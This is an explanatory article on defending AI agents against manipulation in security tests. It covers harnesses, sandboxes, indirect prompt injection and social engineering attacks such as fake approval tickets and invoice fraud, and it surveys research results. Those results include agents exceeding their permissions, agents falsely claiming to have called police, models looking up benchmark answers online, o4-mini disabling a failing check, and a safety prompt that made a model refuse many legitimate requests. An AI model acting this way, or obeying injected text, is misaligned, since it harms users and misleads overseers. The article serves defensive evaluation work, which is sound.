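# Isolated Offline Test Environments and Frozen Models as a Defence Against Manipulation of AI Agents

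## How outside text reaches an AI agent during a security test

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so it can read material and take actions such as sending mail, running commands or editing files. People other than the agent's user write much of what it reads, including web pages, messages, support tickets and software packages, and they can use this material to try to steer the agent. During a security evaluation, which tests how an agent behaves under attack or what damage it could do, such steering can cause real harm and spoil the result.

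Evaluators have three measures against this. An offline environment gives the agent no access to the live internet. A hermetic environment supplies every input from inside, declared and fixed beforehand, so the run fetches and shares nothing. A frozen model keeps the same weights (the numbers learned in training) throughout the evaluation, and evaluators can identify it afterwards. What each measure can stop depends on how outside text reaches the model.

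### The loop and the parts around it

An agent works in a loop. Software assembles an input from the standing instructions, the user's task, a description of each tool and a record of everything so far. The model then produces text, which may include a request to use a tool, for instance to open a message. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the record and calls the model again, until the model returns a final answer or the software reaches a limit. The agent "reads" text only in the sense that the software adds it to the input. The text usually stays there, so a sentence in the third message an agent opens can affect what it does twenty steps later.

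A test adds more parts around the loop. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the agent harness, the software that passes the model its inputs and runs its tool calls, from the evaluation harness, which assigns tasks, records each run and collects the grades. The two are often packaged together, and the word "harness" can refer to both. The tools are the functions the model may request, and the environment is what they act on, such as files, mailboxes and databases. A scorer, or grader, is the logic used to score the run afterwards.

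A scorer can check the transcript, which is the full record of outputs and tool calls, or the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. In Anthropic's example, an agent may finish by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. In a security test, an agent may also take a harmful action and leave it out of an otherwise ordinary final summary.

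A test of an AI agent tests a model and a harness together. El Filali and Bedar (2026) write in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that the input to such a test also includes the task description, the tool interfaces and the initial state of the environment, including the file layout and any mock services. One extra message in a mailbox therefore changes the test, even if nobody on the evaluation team noticed it arrive.

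### Where the sandbox sits

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which the harness executes an agent's actions, so that they cannot reach systems and data outside it. The agent does not usually run entirely inside the sandbox.

One example is the test harness Inspect. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, develops it with Meridian Labs. In UK AISI's *Inspect*, a test consists of datasets, agents, tools and scorers. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes a layout in which both the model and Inspect run outside the sandbox, and Inspect sends commands into it. If the model calls a tool to list the files in a folder, the Inspect process runs the tool's code, which passes a single command to a container, a sealed-off set of processes on the test machine. The container returns the list, and Inspect adds it to the model's input.

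This arrangement protects the harness, because everything that happens in the container begins with a command from outside. It also means that disconnecting the container from the network does not disconnect the agent. According to UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, the documentation for this part of Inspect, tool code runs in the main evaluation process, and only the work it explicitly hands over runs in the container. Removing the container's network connection therefore affects only processes inside it. Inspect's web search tool still works, any custom tool can still reach the internet, and the harness still sends requests to the company that hosts the model. A tester could see every connection attempt from inside the container fail while the agent still reads live web pages.

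UK AISI classifies isolation along three axes: tooling (which tools the model may use), host (whether it can break out to the underlying machine) and network (what it can contact). Host isolation does little against manipulation by text. A malicious support ticket can reach the model without any breakout, because the harness fetches it and passes it to the model as part of the task.

### Why the model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

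Older software had a similar weakness, SQL injection, which programmers have largely fixed. An attacker types a database command into a web form, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the command separate from the values a visitor types, so the database never interprets a value as a command.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. The model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks which tokens are instructions. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate adds hidden text telling it to approve the application. The model may treat that text as the recruiter's instruction. He calls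 such a model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the security term for a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting for it. He concludes that designers can reduce the risk but may never remove it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) traces the same problem to the model's architecture, in which instructions from a trusted user and text from an unknown website enter one sequence of tokens and are processed by the same layers of the network.

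Developers mark which parts of the input are the user's words and which are tool output, and they train models to give tool output less authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) offer an explanation of why these labels work so poorly. They point out that a manager's request to transfer funds is routine but the same request from a stranger may be a disaster, so a model has to know who is speaking. They built probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and trained them on identical passages under different labels so that the probes could learn only the labels' effect on that activity. When they tested a probe on a conversation about gardening, changing the labels made little difference. The probe classed the model's own reasoning as reasoning with 85% probability when the labels were correct, 83% when all labels were removed,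 and 85% when the entire conversation was labelled as the user's words.

The style of the passage had outweighed the label. That case study used only one open model, gpt-oss-20b, but the same pattern appeared in other models when tool output contained text in the style of a user. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the probes showed the least confusion about who was speaking and 70% of the time when they showed the most.

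Indirect prompt injection exploits this weakness. It consists of instructions hidden in material an agent reads, written to redirect it from its user's task. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the concept at a time when most discussion assumed that the attacker was the person typing. They showed that an attacker needs no access to the system at all, only to something the system will later read. The routes they set out still cover most cases:

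- a web page that a search retrieves
- an email that simply arrives
- a comment inside a software package
- a note in the agent's long-term memory, which can compromise it again in a new session after a reset

They also observed that a model that retrieves only personal files or documentation is still open to attack if someone can tamper with those files. Disconnecting from the internet does not remove malicious text already on the disk.

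Greshake and colleagues tested these ideas on Bing Chat, a public product, and on their own applications, which had search, mail and memory tools. In their own applications, every tool returned prepared content and the agent could not contact any real system. These were early examples of the controlled copies that later evaluators relied on. Some routes worked less well than others, and injections into a code-completion tool were much less effective inside larger programs.

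### A supplier payment report

The rest of this discussion uses one invented example. A user asks an office agent only for a report on what a company owes its suppliers. The agent can read and send email, read and post in the company chat, work through a ticket queue, and install software for building its spreadsheet from a package registry, a server that distributes code libraries. Payments need approval from the finance department, but an email to the accounts desk is enough to start one. In the ticket queue, the agent finds a planted ticket falsely stating that finance has approved immediate payment of one supplier's invoice.

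The ticket makes a false claim but contains no command, and the agent may draw the conclusion by itself and write to the accounts desk. Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data could fail here, because the ticket would count as data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues more generally that hostile data can corrupt what an agent does, for instance through the values it passes to its tools, even when the agent follows no outside instruction. The ticket is closer to social engineering, the deceptive use of cues such as authority or a prior agreement. Boots (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, treats social engineering as overlapping with prompt injection.

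The ticket queue is only one of the agent's influence channels, the paths by which text or data from someone else reaches it. Files and notes that were in the environment before the run began are also channels, and so are web pages if any tool can open a link.

| Channel | Who can write to it | What reaches the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | Anyone who has the address | Messages, attachments, quoted earlier replies |
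| Chat | Colleagues, guests, other software agents | Posts and links |
| Ticket queue | Staff, suppliers, automated systems | Ticket text and comments, including the false approval |
| Package registry | Anyone who publishes or takes over a package | Code, comments, documentation, installation messages |
| Web pages | Site owners and people who post there | Search results and linked pages |
| Stored files and notes | Whoever prepared them, and earlier runs of the agent | Reference documents, saved memory |

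### Attacks the tester chose and attacks the tester did not

The tester may have written the planted ticket to find out whether the agent mails the accounts desk. But if a stranger wrote it and it came in through a live ticket queue, it contaminates the test.

Tests of the first kind have a standard form. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, uses scenarios that pair a legitimate user task with a malicious injection task. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* counts an agent as hijacked if it completes the injection task. For the office agent, the user task is the report and the injection task is the payment, so a scorer can check for hijacking by looking in the sent mail for a message to the accounts desk. The scorer should also check whether the agent opened the ticket, because an agent that never came across it has not resisted the injection.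 *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* likewise distinguishes the presence of an injection from the success of an attack.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a large public competition that shows how much a tester has to keep fixed. Each of the competition's 41 scenarios had an ordinary task, a target action and one marked place for the attacker's text. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final reply concealed this. The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted, ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

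Newer models have since replaced those tested. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organisers had rerun the competition through August 2026, with unintended financial transactions among the harms. The percentages cannot be used to predict what happens in an office. Participants could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action they had to bring about, information that real attackers seldom have. But each participant had only one turn and could not follow up on the agent's reply.

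Attacks of the second kind already appear on websites and in email. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, October 2026) describes emails, found by the security company Barracuda, that targeted the human recipient and the recipient's AI assistant at once.

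One campaign closely resembles the invented ticket. In October 2026, Sublime Security, an email security company, described invoice fraud that used prompt injection against email agents. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) reports that the messages went mostly to financial controllers, with invoices of around $88,000. The senders posed as founders or chief executives of the target company and attached fabricated reply chains to make the request look like part of an existing conversation. The messages also contained instructions, invisible to people, for any agent reading the mailbox. These finds show that people are attempting such attacks, but not how often agents comply.

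Suppose a tester connects the office agent to a live mailbox and runs the planted ticket against one model on Monday and another on Thursday. On Wednesday a fraudulent invoice of this sort arrives, so the second model faces an extra attack. If it writes to the accounts desk, a scorer that checks only the sent mail will attribute the message to the planted ticket, and the second model will look weaker than the first because it was tested after the invoice arrived. If the accounts desk is also real, the company may lose the money.

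Shutting every channel would prevent this, but some tests need a channel open. According to UK AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, many of the institute's own evaluations require agents to use services it does not control. Agents may have to browse documentation, work with code repositories or call third-party tools, and some tests study how agents respond to hostile content on the web. Testers running such studies have to let hostile content in, either from the live web, where anyone may add to it during the run, or from a stored copy that only the tester can change.

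## What counts as influence or social engineering of an agent

Everything an agent reads can influence it, and its user wants most of that influence. The office agent reads the ticket queue so that its report will reflect the tickets. A tester who lets hostile text in therefore needs a rule for telling manipulation apart from ordinary information.

### A definition with three conditions

In October 2026 Boots proposed such a rule under the name "synthetic social engineering". It covers cases where a sender deliberately uses misleading messages, evidence or dealings to exploit how an agent responds to social cues and make it act against its authorised objectives. "Synthetic" refers to the recipient, so the sender may be a person, a script or another agent. The authorised objectives include the task, the evidence it requires and the permissions that limit it. An agent that writes an accurate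 report but publishes it without approval therefore acts against its objectives.

An attempt has to meet three conditions:

- The sender has an adversarial purpose.
- The message misrepresents something the agent needs to establish for its task, such as whether finance has approved a payment.
- The sender intends the message to work through a social cue, such as an official role, apparent agreement among several sources, or a promise the agent made earlier.

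Boots takes these cues from research on human persuasion and scams, without assuming that an agent feels trust or duty.

None of the conditions depends on the result. A request that the agent refuses is still an attempt, and an agent may do what the attacker wanted for reasons unrelated to the cue. To show that the cue caused the action, an experimenter has to change the cue and keep everything else the same.

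The planted ticket meets all three conditions without any injected instruction. If it also contained an instruction to write to the accounts desk at once, it would be indirect prompt injection as well. A hidden instruction to send the email, with no claim of authority or approval, is only prompt injection.

Much ordinary influence falls outside the definition. A supplier who quotes the wrong invoice number has made an honest error. A colleague who argues that the report should include disputed invoices honestly disagrees with whoever left them out. A manager who mentions her position to get the report finished sooner is using authorised persuasion, as long as she holds that position and the report is the agent's job. Where the evidence does not establish an adversarial purpose, Boots records the case as indeterminate. Such cases will be common with live messages but should be rare with text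 the tester wrote, because the tester knows its purpose.

Other papers use different definitions. *When Bots Take the Bait* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate a web browser, and its definition does not require a finding about purpose. It counts a case when the agent takes the harmful action a page is pushing and either the page's claims conflict with the background facts the agent has or the action does not fit the user's goal, even if it seems to. Refused attempts are therefore not counted. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in November, restricts the term to conversations of several turns through outside message channels, which would exclude a single planted ticket. Success rates from these studies measure different things, so a reader cannot rank agents by comparing them.

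### Hard cases

Suppose the false ticket comes from a real member of the purchasing team, who signs his own name and writes that purchasing has approved the invoice and has the power to do so. Only finance has that power. If he knows this, he is socially engineering the agent by misrepresenting purchasing's authority, even though he is who he says he is. Boots gives a parallel case in which a service correctly identifies itself as registered, then falsely claims that its registration entitles it to approve publication.

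If the colleague sincerely believes that purchasing can approve invoices, the same words are an honest error rather than manipulation. Neither the agent nor someone who reads the transcript afterwards can tell which it is. In both cases, an agent that writes to the accounts desk has exceeded its task, so a scorer should record what the agent did separately from any label on the message that prompted it.

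If the ticket is true and finance has approved the payment, nobody has deceived the agent. But the user asked for a report, and finance's approval of an invoice does not make the agent responsible for getting it paid. If the agent emailed the accounts desk, it would be acting without authorisation, even though no social engineering had taken place.

Messages also pass through intermediaries. Another agent might summarise the ticket queue and repeat the false approval. *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) treats the summary as a consequence of the original attempt, and counts the summarising agent as a new attacker only if there is separate evidence of an adversarial purpose.

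### Identity, evidence and permission

These cases differ because the ticket raises separate questions about identity, evidence and permission. The login on the ticket system can show who wrote the ticket, but only finance's own records can show whether the approval exists. Whether the agent may ask for a payment depends on what its user has allowed. A trustworthy answer to one of these questions doesn't answer the other two, yet the model receives all three mixed together in a few sentences.

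A version of this problem arose in computer security long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

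Hardy points out that the code for writing debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it. But the compiler now held authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and had no way to specify which one it was using for each file. Checking for forbidden names would not have solved this, since the directory held other sensitive files and some users might have good reason to write there. Hardy's remedy is a capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The user would have had to supply a capability for the output file, and had none for the billing file. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later formalised what it means for a program to be free of such attacks.

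The office agent is in much the same position as the compiler. The company has authorised it to email the accounts desk, the ticket's author has given it a supplier's name and a reason, and the mail system receives only a message from an account that is entitled to send it. The difference that matters for testing is that a language model's response can depend on how someone words the request, whereas the compiler passed on whatever name it received.

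### Appeals to an earlier agreement

Boots tests how much the wording matters. In the experiment, a coordinator agent prepares a short brief about an event or a resource such as meal kits, with help from agents that research, verify and publish. A trusted program supplies the records, schedules the encounters and stores the user's permissions, which no agent's message can change. A hostile agent then tries to get the coordinator to request the brief's external release, which the user has not approved.

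All the agents, including the hostile one, ran on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Boots used the same revision in every run, so a difference between two matched runs could not come from a change in the weights. The experiment had 1,260 episodes: 480 on authority, 240 on earlier agreements, 480 on defences and 60 on an attacker that adapts its messages.

In the test of earlier agreements, the coordinator first agreed to prepare a brief with citations and have it reviewed. Later, the hostile agent proposed external release. In the last sentence of its message, the agent either asked the coordinator to review the proposal "on its merits" or cited the earlier agreement as support for the release. The history, proposal and permissions were identical in both versions.

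The coordinator requested the unauthorised release in 26 of 60 episodes without the appeal and in 58 of 60 with it. The appeal turned an acceptable run into a violation in 32 pairs and never did the reverse. The rate rose from 56.7% to 100% in the event task and from 30% to 93.3% in the resource task.

The coordinator's factual conclusions were correct and supported in all 120 of these episodes, so a scorer that graded only the brief would have passed every one.

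Two further conditions complicate the picture.

| What came before the release proposal | Unauthorised requests | Episodes in which the agents completed the required work |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier exchange | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| A bare acknowledgement | 4 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| A limited agreement | 26 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| A limited agreement and a later appeal to it | 58 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

With no earlier exchange, the coordinator overstepped every time. The limited agreement may have restrained it, perhaps because it spelled out what the coordinator had agreed to do, and the appeal may then have removed most of that restraint. Boots does not draw this conclusion, and the comparison cannot establish it, because the whole preceding conversation differed. But the comparison does suggest that the coordinator was prone to overstep even without the appeal. The low count after a bare acknowledgement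 does not show that the coordinator was safe either, because in those episodes it never commissioned the work, and in 38 of them it marked unsupported claims as verified.

The main result may also have a simpler explanation than pressure to be consistent. The sentence about the earlier agreement may have made the release seem more relevant, or may have read more like an instruction. Boots did not try other phrasings.

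Still, similar appeals worked in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran 126,000 conversations with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on. They asked the models for help making regulated drugs, using either one of seven classic persuasion techniques or a control prompt of similar length and tone. Across all seven techniques, compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. In the commitment test, where the model had first answered an easier request, compliance rose from 47% to 83%.

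In that test, the persuaded model and the control had different histories, whereas Boots kept the history fixed and changed one sentence. The speaker was also the model's own user, and the models had no tools to misuse, so the result concerns a model's refusal rules rather than the permissions a user gives an agent. An earlier study by the same group found a larger effect, from 33.4% to 72.1%, using an easier request and GPT-4o mini, an older model without reasoning.

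Wu and colleagues found that text can also sway an agent by presenting a harmful step as part of its current task. They asked agents to register for a course and planted an extra request at the end of the form. The agents complied 55.0% of the time when the request stood alone, 78.4% when a line above it described the step as necessary to complete registration for that course, and 48.4% when the line named a different course. The published rates for individual agents are all close to multiples of one-twelfth, which suggests about a dozen runs in each condition, so the smaller differences deserve little weight.

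### Claims of authority

The evidence on authority is less consistent. Boots tested it in two ways. In the first test, the record that would confirm a figure was missing, and the hostile agent asked the coordinator to mark the figure as verified anyway. In half of the 120 episodes, the hostile agent added that it certified the figure as "the verification coordinator". The coordinator never complied, with or without the title. In the second test, the hostile agent sought the unapproved release, and the coordinator requested it in all 60 episodes of both versions.

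The second result cannot show whether authority matters, because the rate was already 100% without the title and could not rise. The coordinator ignored the limits of its permission with or without the title, which is a serious failure. The result for the missing record is more informative because the rate could have risen and did not, though 60 episodes cannot show that the model is immune.

Two other studies found that signs of authority had an effect. In the authority test by Meincke and colleagues, compliance was 25% when the prompt attributed the question to an unknown woman and 35% when it named Marie Curie. Wu and colleagues took web pages that impersonated trusted organisations and removed words such as "official", "government" and "bank". Average attack success fell by 14.3%, and for one agent, Agent-E, by 30.8%. In its original logs, Agent-E had cited the need to comply with government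 regulations. Without such words on the page, its logs for the same task referred to not disclosing personal information.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Meincke's and Wu's groups measured whether a model does what someone asks, while the one informative result in Boots concerns whether a model will record an unsupported fact as verified. A title could affect whether a model complies without changing how it handles evidence. Testing that would require a single model whose baseline rates on both measures have room to rise or fall.

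### Several sources repeating one claim

An attacker can also make a claim look better supported by having several sources repeat it. Boots examined this in November 2026 in a second experiment of 1,080 units, with the same small model and the same two tasks. In the part on apparent agreement, the coordinator saw another agent's private assessment and three reports of a false claim. The reports came either from one publisher or from several that all relied on the same unsupported assertion.

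The coordinator wrongly marked the claim as verified in 45 of 60 cases with one publisher and 47 of 60 with several, a difference that could easily be chance. It was wrong every time in both versions of the event task, so only the resource task could show an increase, and its error rate rose from 50% to 56.7%. Adding publishers made little difference because one was already enough to mislead the coordinator in most cases.

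That is hard to reconcile with the authority test in the first experiment, where the same model never verified the figure whose record was missing, although it did verify some unsupported claims elsewhere in that experiment. The set-ups differed in several ways. Three finished reports and a colleague's assessment may look more like evidence than a bare request does, but Boots did not compare the two directly. When the reports were true and properly supported, the coordinator reached the correct conclusion in all 60 cases.

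Meincke and colleagues did find an effect of social proof, the tendency to follow what others do. Compliance rose from 57% to 76% when the prompt added that students commonly look for different ways of making the substance. Saying directly that a behaviour is common may be a stronger cue than the one in the Boots experiment, where agents saw a larger number of publishers but were also shown that the reports had the same origin.

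Boots also ran a network of twelve legitimate agents and fed one of them misleading reports from a single source. Letting the agents publish reports for one another did not spread the damage further. Violations occurred at 132 of 330 positions both with and without publication, because private handoffs between agents already carried the false material. But 21 of the 90 reports the agents published contained wrong values marked as verified, and these remained available for anyone to reuse.

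Correcting the source repaired only part of this. In one version, all twelve agents received a plain correction that named the original source. In another, the correction also listed the later reports that depended on it. Decisions were still invalid at 52 of 360 positions with the plain correction and at 29 of 360 with the list. The agents amended 16 of 63 faulty reports with the plain correction and 36 of 63 with the list. Of the eight main comparisons, only the one on invalid decisions remained statistically significant after adjustment for the number of tests. The corrections with lists were also longer, which may account for some of the benefit.

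Clearing the conversation history did not help the agents recover. They reached correct, supported decisions in 57 of 120 cases with a cleared history and in 62 of 120 with the old one.

### Manipulation over a long conversation

The hostile messages in these experiments were mostly fixed in advance, whereas a human fraudster adjusts to the victim's replies. Boots compared a fixed attacker with one that could respond, but all 30 episodes with each attacker ended in a violation, so the comparison could not show which was more dangerous.

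He and colleagues built their benchmark around such conversations. It has 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, in which a personal agent handles payments, messages, travel and other business through more than 30 simulated applications. The team based the tasks on real fraud cases, with help from anti-fraud specialists. GPT-5.4 played the attacker, which could only send messages, not change the agent's standing instructions or the output of its tools. An attack succeeded if the agent sent unauthorised money or revealed sensitive information.

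In one task the attacker poses as the user's mother and says his father is in hospital. She asks for $50 for parking and food, then $100 for a prescription, and eventually sends a fake billing page and asks for a password. The researchers repeatedly saw agents agree to a trivial sum and then judge each larger request in isolation. They did not run a matched version without the small first request, so it is unclear how much the first payment contributed.

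Each of the eleven untrained models was vulnerable to some of the attacks. Attack success rates in Chinese ranged from 16.9% for GPT-6 to 84.3% for Qwen3-8B. In the English tests, which did not include GPT-6, they ranged from 38.8% to 94.4%. The models' rankings changed with the language. The rate for GPT-5.4 rose from 18.1% in Chinese to 43.1% in English, while the rate for Gemini 3.1 fell from 52.5% to 38.8%.

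The agents seldom checked what the attacker told them. DeepSeek-v4 checked most often, but in the Chinese tasks it verified only 31.6% of the claims that came up for checking and lost to the attacker 75% of the time. GPT-6 verified only 13.8% and lost least often, apparently because it was generally cautious. Attacks succeeded far more often in the harder tasks where the agent could no longer reach the relatives who would have denied the story. In the hardest tasks, an accomplice answered the agent's call and confirmed the story.

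Some apparent resistance consisted only of false claims. An agent would write that it had already called the police when it had called no tool. A scorer that believed such statements would wrongly record that the agent had defended itself.

The researchers also had the attacker add injected commands, such as an order to ignore safety rules. In Chinese, these commands raised the success rate from 18.1% to 68.8% against GPT-5.4 and from 16.9% to 42.5% against GPT-6. Against Claude Opus 4.6 they lowered it from 35.0% to 15.6%, probably because the crude command led the model to treat the whole conversation as suspect. An agent's resistance to prompt injection is therefore a poor guide to its resistance to plausible lies, and vice versa.

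The benchmark covers only text and uses one model as the attacker. When the researchers repeated a small sample of attacks, the results varied by about seven percentage points on average.

### Which safeguards changed what the agents did

In the first experiment by Boots, telling an agent more about where a message came from made violations more frequent. The coordinator violated its limits in 47.5% of attacks when the display showed only the sender's authenticated identity, and in 76.25% when it also traced each claim back to its origin. Boots has no established explanation for the increase. The visible chain of sources may have made the material look more official, but the experiment did not test that.

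Adding checks on evidence and scope reduced violations to 15%. These checks gave the coordinator trusted results on whether each claim was supported, and instructions to compare the proposed action with what the user had allowed. All the violations in this part of the experiment were requests for unauthorised release. With the checks in place, the coordinator also completed all 80 harmless tasks, including 40 that required it to request a release the user had approved, so the lower rate did not come from refusing everything.

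In the second experiment, Boots repeated the user's actual permissions to the agents and told them to check each action against those permissions. In the runs that began with misleading reports, the coordinators kept making unauthorised requests at all 90 positions, with or without this reminder. The checks in the first experiment came together with trusted results about the evidence, so something other than the reminder about scope may explain their success. Neither experiment separates the effect of the reminder from that of the trusted results.

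In both experiments an external gate compared each requested action with the user's real permissions and blocked every unapproved release. Its design guaranteed this result, because it ignored how the model had interpreted anyone's messages. This is close to the remedy for the confused deputy, since permission no longer depends on the deputy's judgment. A gate prevents unapproved actions but leaves the agent just as easy to mislead, so a tester has to count the requests the gate rejects. The office agent's emails to the accounts desk would need the same kind of gate, which would check for finance's own approval before any payment.

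The two experiments cover one model with about four billion parameters, two fictional tasks and a narrow set of phrasings. The effects may differ in size in a larger model.

Wu and colleagues tested more varied attacks, though on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. They ran five open-source web agents through 500 tasks on imitation web pages, and the attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time on average. On laboratory copies of 26 real websites, attack success was 12.4% lower, mainly because the agents struggled with the more complex pages. They then added a separate check before the agent carried out its plan. The check compared the page with the known background and the planned action with the user's goal. It cut attack success by an average of 78.1% relative to the undefended agents, while completion of ordinary tasks dropped from 81.7% to 79.0%. The check still missed subtle contradictions on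 pages with a lot of text, and it could be too permissive when the user's instructions were vague.

General safety warnings in the agent's instructions were the weakest defence in that study. They were more effective in a study by He and colleagues, where a safety prompt reduced attack success against GPT-5.4 in Chinese from 18.1% to 0.6%, and against GLM-5 from 61.8% to 36.9%. But GPT-5.4 with the prompt also refused 55% of legitimate requests from real contacts, and when the attacker also injected commands, attacks on it succeeded in 45% of tasks.

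## Offline: cutting the agent off from the live internet

Warnings and checks are meant to change how an agent responds to a misleading message. Testers can also keep the message from reaching the agent, most simply by disconnecting it from the internet. "Offline" covers several arrangements, each of which leaves different channels open.

### Degrees of offline

The loosest arrangement is filtered access, in which the agent can reach any site not on a blocklist. Testers use it to keep agents away from particular material, such as a site that hosts the answers to the test. It does little to protect the office agent, because an attacker can put a page on a site that isn't blocked, and mail, chat and tickets still reach the agent.

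An allowlist blocks every address by default except those on the list. The office agent might be allowed to reach only the package registry and the mail server. That shuts out most of the web, but strangers can still put text on both, because an allowlist controls only which machines the agent contacts. A code-hosting site such as GitHub is a single entry on the list but carries text from millions of strangers.

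The tester can collect web pages beforehand and have the agent's search and browsing tools read only from that stored copy, so nobody can add or change a page during the run. The copy covers only web pages, so the tester has to handle packages, mail, chat and tickets separately.

Test machines on a network with no external route can exchange data with one another but cannot reach the internet. Outside text can still get in if a machine the agent reads from has its own internet connection. Suppose the office agent reads the company's real mail server over an internal network. A supplier's message sent over the internet can then reach the agent through that server, even though the agent has never connected to anything outside. Testers therefore have to check who can write each piece of text the agent reads, as well as checking the agent's own connections.

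A physically separate network has no cable or wireless link to any other, so people carry data in, usually on a disk. Nobody outside can send the office agent a message during the run, but everything the staff copied in beforehand is still there, and so are any other agents on the same network.

| Degree | What closes for the office agent | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered access | Web pages on blocked sites | All other web pages, mail, chat, tickets, packages, stored files |
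| Allowlist | Sites and services that are not on the list | Whatever other people can write on a permitted service, stored files |
| Stored copy of the web | Web pages written or changed after collection | Text already in the copy; mail, chat, tickets and packages if they are live |
| No external route | Live web pages and the public package registry | Internal services, including any that pass on outside messages; stored files |
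| Physically separate network | All live traffic from outside | Everything that staff copied in, messages between machines inside |

Testers can combine these arrangements, for instance by placing a stored copy of the web on a network with no external route. The setup has to cover every tool, including those that run in the harness rather than in the container. A tester can check this by publishing a harmless page with a unique phrase on the live web and trying to fetch it with each tool.

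### What agents look up when they can

Live internet access can spoil a test result even if nobody is trying to deceive the agent. CAISI uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a task with information that the evaluator did not intend it to have and that it would lack in the situation the test imitates. In training contamination, by contrast, the answers were already in the model's training data. A benchmark published after a model's release cannot have been in its training data, but the agent may still find the answers online during the test.

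In November 2025 CAISI published the results of a search for cheating in the logs of its own past evaluations. It used a language model to search the transcripts, and people then checked each successful case. One of the benchmarks was Cybench, a set of 40 challenges taken from hacking competitions, in which the agent has to find a secret string called a flag. Competitors often post write-ups of their solutions after a competition ends. GPT-5 used such write-ups to solve challenges three times, and o3, an earlier OpenAI model, did so once. In one transcript, GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough, searched it for text in the format of a flag and submitted the match. CAISI found no cases of the other models solving challenges this way.

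In the second case, SWE-bench Verified, agents must fix real past bugs in open-source software libraries. The maintainers have since fixed these bugs, so newer versions of the libraries contain the answers. CAISI had given the agents internet access so that they could install the software their tasks depended on. In two of 498 tasks, o3 read a newer version of the library and used it to write a successful fix. Its methods included fetching the code from GitHub and installing the latest release with a package manager, the kind of tool the internet access was meant for. An allowlist containing only the package registry would have blocked the GitHub download but allowed the installation.

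Two tasks out of 498 change a score by only 0.4 percentage points, but CAISI warns that its search may have missed cases, and the models are now more than a year old. CAISI also found that attempts to solve tasks in unintended ways were much more common than successes, although many of these attempts, such as guessing the flag, did not need the internet.

Others have found larger effects. According to NIST, the US standards agency to which CAISI belongs, the evaluation company Scale AI caught models searching for benchmark answers online. When it blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%. The drop is only a rough guide to how much the models had been cheating, because copies of the questions may exist on sites that were not blocked, and Hugging Face also hosts material that an agent could legitimately use.

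NIST judges these cases by what the evaluator intended, regardless of whether the agent broke an explicit rule or should have known better. If an agent looks up an answer in a test of problem-solving, the score no longer measures problem-solving. Comparisons between models also become unfair, because a model that keeps to the intended method can score lower than one that finds the answer online. NIST cites researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic who gave models impossible versions of common benchmarks, which they could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

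The competitors who posted Cybench solutions were not trying to influence an agent, so their posts are not social engineering under the definition Boots uses. But an attacker could put a false solution or a hidden instruction on a page that looks like a walkthrough. An agent searching for a walkthrough may open that page, and the attacker's text would then enter the model's input just as the real flag did.

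Cutting the internet connection does not remove every leaked answer. CAISI found that agents had obtained a Cybench flag from a configuration file accidentally left within their reach. In SWE-bench Verified, the history stored with a library's code can include changes made after the fault appeared. Claude Opus 4 looked at some of these later changes, though CAISI found no case in which it viewed the fix for its own task. Isolation also does not prevent agents from gaming the scorer. When asked to fix a fault that made a check in the code fail, OpenAI's o4-mini disabled the check, which did not require internet access.

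### The UK institute's open-internet tests

Live internet access can harm people who have nothing to do with the test, as well as contaminate scores. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a test on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to solve a security challenge. The institute tested seven models over a total of 122 runs to compare an existing range with a new one. It deliberately gave the agents access to the open internet, partly because a human attacker would have it and partly so that the agents could download tools. It also switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do.

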